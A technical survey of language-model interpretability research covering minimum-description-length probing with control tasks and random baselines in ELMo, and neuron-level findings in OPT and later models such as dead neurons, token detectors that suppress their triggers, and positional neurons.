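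Training with the variational code also left smaller probes for the real tags than for the control tags. At layer 0, it left 33 and 49 neurons in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the control tags. At layer 1, it left 55 and 35 for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the control tags.

Voita and Titov then tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of between 50 and 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the control tags in eight of the ten settings, all except the two with 50 units per layer, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. With the variational code, the length stayed between 159 and 163 kbits for the real tags and ranged from 254 to 336 kbits for the control tags. With the online code, the length for the control tags ranged from 275 to 438 kbits. In these tests, the probe settings affected the size of the gap between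 real and control tags, but not which had the shorter code.

Voita and Titov call accuracy "wrong" in those eight settings, which assumes that real tags should always score higher than random ones. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject this reasoning. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, and they ask why researchers should penalize memorization when people also memorize much of their language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that representations can't contain the random labels. Its prompting-based probe scored 74% on random tags, although other tests had suggested it was the most selective probe. The 96.3% accuracy at layer 0 correctly measures how well a probe can recover the control tags, while codelength measures how much learning it takes to recover them.

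The same distinction matters when comparing layers 1 and 2. Either layer can have slightly higher accuracy depending on the random seed, but codelengths are clearly shorter for layer 1. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, however, was more selective on layer 2 (31.4 points) than on layer 1 (26.0). They suggest that probes on layer 1 can more easily use word identity as a clue. A short code is compatible with that explanation, since codelength doesn't measure whether the probe uses word identity or something more abstract.

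### Trained and untrained networks

For the second check, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random matrices and compared the result with the trained model on seven tasks, including labeling parts of speech, identifying people and places, and deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. For part of speech at layer 1, accuracy was 97.8% with the trained model and 95.7% with the random one, while the online codes were 192 and 294 kbits. The trained model had the shorter code in every comparison but one. The exception was the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the trained model's layer 2 had a variational code of 56.8 kbits, against 54.3 for the random model.

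The description length for part of speech was 462 kbits using layer 0 alone. Mixing in context through layers with random weights reduced it by 168 kbits, compared with 270 kbits for trained layers.

*Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) offers another explanation for the high accuracy of untrained models. Many test items in 17 common probing datasets also appear in the training data, so a probe can classify them by memorization. Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed the items that a simple memorization rule could label correctly and measured accuracy again, using BERT and a related model. On one dataset about dividing sentences into phrases, accuracy fell by 10% for trained BERT and 32% for a random version. The random models lost more accuracy than the trained ones on 11 of the 17 datasets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that ordinary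 probes can distinguish trained from random models once the data are clean, and that MDL probes aren't "inherently better". However, cleaning the data requires finding the shortcut first, and it made little difference on several of the datasets.

### Why the layers differ

The random model's layers 1 and 2 have almost identical codelengths, but in the trained model layer 2 has a longer variational code than layer 1 on all seven tasks. To explain this, Voita and Titov cite an earlier study of how training shapes representations.

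In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained transformers with the same architecture, data and starting weights on three tasks. One learned to translate, another to predict the next token, and a third to restore missing tokens using the context on both sides (masked language modeling, which is how BERT learns). At each layer, the researchers collected 5 million vectors for the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted them into 10,000 clusters. They then estimated the mutual information between a vector's cluster and the token it came from.

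The next-token model lost much more information about the current token than the translation encoder did, the contrast Voita described in the 2020 keynote. In the masked model, this information declined as the vector took in context, then recovered in the top two layers, where the model has to predict the token. Estimates of mutual information are unreliable for vectors this long, so the researchers also checked how often a vector's nearest neighbors came from the same word, rather than from similar words such as "is" and "was". This second measure produced very similar curves.

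These results also fit Zhang and Bowman's finding about neighboring words, since nothing has pushed an untrained network to discard information. ELMo learned by predicting words, so its upper layer may have discarded some information about the current word. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Voita and Titov didn't train versions of ELMo on other objectives. Layer 2 is also marginally better than layer 1 on two of the seven tasks when measured with the online code.

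In the 2019 study, rare tokens had an extreme influence on other tokens in the first layer of the translation encoder. This influence disappeared when the researchers randomly replaced 10% of the input tokens during training. They concluded that the attention head that prefers rare words is probably a result of overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training data that don't hold elsewhere.

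### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues object to the common preference for simple probes. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a property and a representation. Every probe gives a lower bound on this information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, so they argue that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large.

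Under this definition, if BERT never produces the same vectors for two different sentences, its vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, because one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them. A perfect probe would then reveal something about English but nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues' estimates of information about part of speech were higher for BERT than for fastText, whose word vectors ignore context, in only five of the eleven languages they tested. They concluded that researchers should look for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", but didn't provide one themselves.

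Voita and Titov reply that codelength already measures this. Its data part is related to mutual information, and its model part measures the effort of extracting the information. Whitney, Song and colleagues give an example in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) that shows why the model part matters. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plan, but is of little use to someone who can't break the code.

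The reply is convincing, but it makes the result depend on the probe and how it is trained. A different kind of probe or training procedure could make other information easy to extract. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), which applies the online code to the fine-tuning of neural networks, notes that the codelength depends on the learning algorithm. Voita and Titov's ten settings are reassuring only for small networks of one general type.

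Codelength also depends on the amount of data, as Whitney and colleagues show. Suppose the quickly learned labels in the earlier example continue to take 0.25 bits each. With another representation, the first 1,000 labels take 900 bits, but later ones take only 0.05 each. The first representation has the shorter code up to 2,750 labels, and the second does after that. The ELMo layer with the shortest code for part of speech also changed, from layer 0 with 461 labeled words to layer 1 with 474,838.

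Whitney and colleagues propose that researchers first decide what loss $\varepsilon$ counts as success, and then add up only the loss above that level:

$$m_{\text{SDL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon)$$

$L(i)$ is the expected loss of a probe trained on $i$ examples. Once a probe reaches the target loss $\varepsilon$, more data no longer changes this "surplus description length". If no probe reaches it, the method gives only a lower bound, which is a sign that it is too early to rank the representations. With the full ELMo data and a target of 0.1, layer 1 had a surplus of 2,765, layer 2 had 7,070, and layer 0 never reached the target. This agrees with Voita and Titov's ranking, so the objection matters most for small datasets. A drawback of the method is that researchers have to choose $\varepsilon$.

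### Encoded information need not be used

A probe can find information that the model ignores. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this by removing a property from BERT's final representations and checking whether BERT could still predict words. To remove the property, they trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label.

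Removing detailed part-of-speech information lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 56%, so most of the drop came from losing that particular information. A probe could identify the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. Elazar and colleagues caution that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. They measured probe accuracy, not codelength, but codelength has the same limitation, because a short code shows only that a probe can extract the information easily.

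MDL probes remain in use. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) use them in research on explaining language models. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines several of the methods above to study Chronos, a time series model. It measures online codelength for information about frequencies and compares it with a control task. Because probing gives only correlational evidence, the paper also tests for a causal effect by removing this information from the representations with a method called LEACE.

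## Dead neurons, token detectors and positional neurons

Probes test what a token's vector contains, but not which parts of the model put it there. One source is the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed an account of what these layers do. Voita's 2023 neurons paper supports part of that account and contradicts another.

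### Neurons as keys and values

Geva and colleagues call a neuron's weights in the first matrix its key $k_i$, and its row of the second matrix its value $v_i$. If one leaves out constant terms, the layer computes

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the token's vector and $f$ is the nonlinear function. Geva and colleagues' claim is that a key responds to a pattern in the text, and that the matching value favors tokens likely to come next.

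To test the first half of this claim, they sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, most patterns were shallow, such as ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, more of them concerned meaning, such as a connection with television shows.

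For the second half, they needed a way to read a value as a prediction. A language model's last step is to score every token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final vector in the residual stream with an output vector for that token. Geva and colleagues applied the same step to a single neuron's value:

$$\text{score}_i(t) = v_i \cdot e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the output vector of token $t$. The active neuron pushes the prediction toward $t$ if the score is positive and away from $t$ if it is negative. This calculation, called projection onto the vocabulary, ignores what later layers do with the neuron's contribution.

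In the upper layers, a neuron's highest-scoring token matched the next token in the text that most activated the neuron up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. Geva and colleagues suggest that lower layers may represent tokens differently from the output, in which case projecting these layers' values onto the vocabulary could be misleading.

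### Recording which neurons are on

Geva and colleagues examined one model, while Voita and colleagues compared the whole range of OPT models. They recorded only whether each neuron was on or off at each token, which is unambiguous with ReLU. They chose feed-forward neurons because features are more likely to line up with them than with coordinates of the residual stream. Researchers can also study both the inputs that activate these neurons and the vectors they add.

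The method requires no training, and the researchers kept only one layer of the model on the GPU at a time, so a single GPU was enough even for the 66B model. To look for dead neurons, they used more than 20 million tokens from Wikipedia, Reddit, Hacker News, mathematics problems, code, legal texts, European Parliament proceedings, medical abstracts and Stack Exchange. For the other experiments, they used more than 5 million tokens from a smaller set of sources.

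### Neurons that never activate

In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of the neurons (about 25,000 per layer) never activated. These dead neurons were common only in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons activated less often.

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly represent shallow features, such as which word is present. These features are few enough that a large model can dedicate some neurons to single features and still have many left over. Later layers represent meaning, which involves far more possible concepts than there are neurons, so each neuron has to help represent many concepts and is active more often.

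"Dead" is a strong word for a neuron that didn't activate in a sample. If the 20 million tokens were independent, zero activations would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 in 10 million, at 95% confidence. A neuron with that rate would have activated about 27,000 times during one pass through OPT's 180 billion training tokens. The real bound is looser because neighboring tokens aren't independent, and a neuron might respond to a kind of text that the sample didn't include.

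Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some dead neurons may respond to very rare patterns. They argue that this would support their explanation, since such a neuron would be an extreme case of one dedicated to a specific feature. A neuron that can't activate at all is weaker evidence, because it could be an accident of training. ReLU passes no gradient back through an inactive neuron, so training can't correct the weights of a neuron that is inactive for every token. Counting dead neurons doesn't distinguish these accidents from spare capacity.

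### Neurons for particular words

Many of the active neurons in the early layers respond to very few tokens. The researchers call a neuron a token detector if it meets two conditions. First, at most five tokens must account for at least 95% of its activations. Second, once the researchers drop any of those tokens that activate the neuron less than 95% of the times they occur, the remaining tokens must still account for at least 95% of its activations. They exclude the token that marks the beginning of a text because it activates many neurons.

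Suppose a neuron activates 1,000 times, 600 of them on "weather" and 380 on "Weather". If "weather" occurs 610 times in the data and "Weather" 390 times, the neuron activates on more than 95% of the occurrences of each. Together the two tokens account for 98% of its activations, so it is a token detector. If "Weather" instead occurs 800 times, the neuron activates on fewer than half of them, so the test excludes that token. "weather" alone accounts for only 60% of the activations, so the neuron is not a token detector.

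The 66B model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its more than 2 million neurons. Most of them respond to variants of one word that differ in capitalization, ending or a preceding space. The criteria are strict, so neurons that fail them may still have recognizable triggers. A neuron with three or four separate patterns, like the average one in Geva and colleagues' sample, would usually fail.

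No layer of the 66B model has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together cover more than 10,000, because each layer mostly detects tokens that the layers below it don't. Voita and colleagues compare the layers to an ensemble. They found the same pattern for three-token sequences, and the number of these sequences with a detector jumps at the 30B model.

### Does the model erase the current token?

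Earlier work had used projection onto the vocabulary to see which tokens a neuron promotes. Voita and colleagues also looked at the tokens with the lowest scores. One detector in layer 5 of the 66B model activates on "weather" and its variants. The tokens it promotes include "patterns" (0.11) and "conditions" (0.10), which often follow "weather". The variants of "weather" itself are near the bottom, at about −0.07. The two lowest scores, −0.08, belong to the word pieces "bart" and "antry", which have no obvious connection with weather.

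For more than 80% of the token detectors, the neuron's update points away from the tokens that trigger the neuron. About half would do so if the directions were unrelated. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly removes information about the current token, rather than only obscuring it with updates about the next one. To their knowledge, this was the first example of a mechanism specialized in removing information from the residual stream. It could help explain the 2019 finding that models trained to predict the next token lose information about the current token from layer to layer.

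The paper infers from the neurons' weights that they remove information about the current token, without switching any neurons off. OPT uses the same token vectors at the input and the output, so a negative score does mean that the update opposes the token's input vector. By layer 5, however, the model may have copied the token's identity into other directions, which this update would leave intact. The on/off records also don't show how strongly a detector activates, so they don't show how much it subtracts. One could test the conclusion by switching the detectors off and checking whether a probe then finds the current token more easily in later layers.

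Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe Voita's token detectors more simply, as neurons that suppress repetitions. A negative score for "weather" makes "weather" less likely as the next token, and few sentences contain the same word twice in a row. This description and the earlier one both fit the same weights, and only an experiment on later layers could show whether the model also loses access to the word.

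### Neurons that respond to position

While looking for dead neurons, Voita and colleagues noticed some that activated only at the first few positions of a text, whatever it was about. They then searched for neurons whose activity depends on position, using texts of $T = 2{,}048$ tokens. Let $f_p$ be the fraction of texts in which a neuron is on at position $p$, and $f$ the fraction of all tokens for which it is on. The mutual information between activation and position is

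$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

A neuron that is on equally often at every position scores 0. One that is always on in the first half of the text and always off in the second scores 0.69, the maximum when information is measured in nats (using natural logarithms). The researchers call a neuron positional if it scores above 0.05.

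This threshold favors neurons that respond to wide ranges of positions, so the search may exclude the very neurons that prompted it. A neuron that is on at exactly the first 10 positions scores only about 0.03 nats, so the search misses it even though position completely determines its activity. It would have to cover the first 18 positions to pass. A neuron that is on for 34% of tokens in the first half of the text and 66% in the second scores 0.052 and passes, even though something other than position must determine whether it is on at any given token.

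Voita and colleagues sort positional neurons by how their activation frequency changes along the text. Oscillatory neurons switch on and off repeatedly, and the clearest ones are always on within certain position ranges and always off outside them. Other neurons have one range where they are always on and another where they are always off, for example before and after some point. A weaker type has only one of these two ranges, and the rest have neither, though their activation frequency still varies with position.

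In the second layer of the 125M model, ten strongly oscillatory neurons have similar patterns, shifted to different positions in the text. Together they cover all 2,048 positions, and none is redundant. This is good evidence that they form a system, since ten unrelated neurons would be unlikely to fit together this way.

Oscillatory neurons are the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models have none. Voita and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models rely less on absolute position. However, when they trained a 125-million-parameter model, oscillatory neurons were absent after 50,000 and 150,000 batches and present after 300,000, so the difference between small and large OPT models might depend on how they were trained as well as on their size. Larger models could also represent exact position through combinations of neurons, which a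 search for single neurons would miss.

OPT uses learned position vectors, but researchers had already found that language models learn about position even without them. To find out how, Voita and colleagues trained two 125M-parameter models on 3 billion tokens of web text, one with position vectors and one without. The model without them also developed strong positional neurons, but no oscillatory ones. It can infer position because each token has access only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of 1 at position 1, 0.1 at position 10 and 0.01 at position 100, so the size of the first token's contribution can indicate the current position.

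### What remains of the key-value view

Token detectors fit Geva and colleagues' account well. The key of the weather neuron responds to a word, and its value favors words that often follow it. Strongly positional neurons don't fit the account, because their keys respond to no pattern in the text and, according to Voita and colleagues, their values don't seem to favor any meaningful set of next tokens. Voita and colleagues conclude that the roles of feed-forward layers are "still poorly understood".

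Positional neurons are counterexamples to the claim that every neuron matches a textual pattern, but the claim could still be true of most neurons. Geva and colleagues could easily have missed them. They sampled only ten neurons per layer and split the training text into sentences, so their annotators couldn't have noticed a neuron that is on between, say, positions 500 and 700. The near-zero agreement between keys and values in the lower layers was already a sign that the second half of the account applies mainly to upper layers.

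Researchers still find it useful to treat neurons as keys and values. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary neurons with the features found by sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split a model's activations into simpler parts. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, probes for specific concepts averaged 87.6% accuracy with neurons and 87.9% with autoencoder features. People who examined the features by hand found meaningful ones about equally often with both methods.

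### How far the findings extend

The 350M model is an exception within the OPT family. It has positional neurons but no dead ones, and its neurons don't specialize in a few tokens as those of the other models do. It applies layer normalization, the rescaling step, after its attention and feed-forward layers, while the other models apply it before. Voita and colleagues think this is the reason, though they didn't train two otherwise identical models to check. If they are right, this seemingly minor design choice can affect whether people can interpret a model's neurons.

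The closest replication on another model is *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, in which Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points. They found that 1–5% of neurons activate on the same inputs in every copy. The most common type activates on one word or word piece and appears mostly in the first two layers. Using Voita and colleagues' method, they also found neurons with various positional patterns, concentrated in the first three layers. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother function similar to ReLU, so neither kind of neuron depends on activations being exactly zero.

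Voita and colleagues write that this work also confirmed their finding about suppression, but the resemblance is looser. Gurnee and colleagues' suppression neurons are mostly in the last layers and lower the scores of possible next tokens, such as years. Those that suppress years activate more often when the next token is a year, so they seem to moderate a prediction. Voita's detectors are in early layers and respond to the current token. Gurnee and colleagues also found early neurons whose output weights nearly reverse their input weights, which would reduce whatever the neurons detect, but these neurons are active very often, while a token detector is active only when its word appears.

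*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) provides some causal evidence that neurons shared between copies matter. Setting their outputs to zero changed the model's predictions, and the neurons in early layers appeared especially important. The experiment treated universal neurons as one group, so it doesn't separate the effects of word neurons, positional neurons and other types.

Most newer models have gated feed-forward layers, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. One of them, the gate, passes through a smooth function such as SiLU, which gives small negative values where ReLU gives zero. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, therefore counted a neuron as dead if the output of this function always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. For OPT they kept the requirement of exact zeros. They measured three layers of each model and found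 these percentages of dead neurons at ordinary 16-bit precision:

| Model | Function | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B and 7B) | SiLU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Dead neurons aren't limited to ReLU models, since Phi-2 has them too. Singh and Sajjad suspect that SiLU explains their absence from the other models, but the pair's definition of a dead neuron may exaggerate the contrast. SiLU gives values below −0.1 for inputs between roughly −3.5 and −0.2, so a neuron can count as alive even if ReLU would always have set it to zero. Ye and colleagues likewise found that 99.9% of neurons in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and all of them in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, had a positive activation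 at least once. That is weak evidence, because OPT also has few dead neurons in its middle layers, and a gated activation is positive whenever its two factors have the same sign.

Suppression also looks different in gated models. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 of them, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Neurons in the early and middle layers tended to add more of the direction they detected, while those near the end tended to reduce it. This is roughly the reverse of OPT, where early detectors suppress their triggers. Gerstner and Schütze question how far Voita's result generalizes, but note that she and her co-authors didn't classify neurons by comparing these weights.

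A gated layer that opposes part of its input may not be targeting specific information. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) found that the next gated layer counteracts an average direction in the residual stream by 15% to 46% of its size. It did not specifically target what the previous layer had just written, since it reduced contributions taken from other tokens by as much or more. They attribute most of the effect to the small negative values of nearly closed gates. OPT-1.3B, the only OPT model they tested, showed no such general damping, so the suppression Voita and colleagues found in OPT is less likely to be a by-product of the same effect.

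The evidence on position in newer models concerns attention heads. Llama, Qwen and Mistral use rotary encoding, which is meant to convey the distance between tokens, not their absolute positions. But *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) found heads in all three whose attention depends on absolute position. Once distance was accounted for, absolute position explained up to 5% of the variation in a single head's attention in Llama, 11% in Qwen and 24% in Mistral. In Llama, the average effect was about the same on random tokens as on ordinary text. When the researchers let tokens also attend to later tokens, the effect shrank to between 9% and 35% of its original size. Most of it therefore came from one-way attention, which also provides information about position in models without position vectors.
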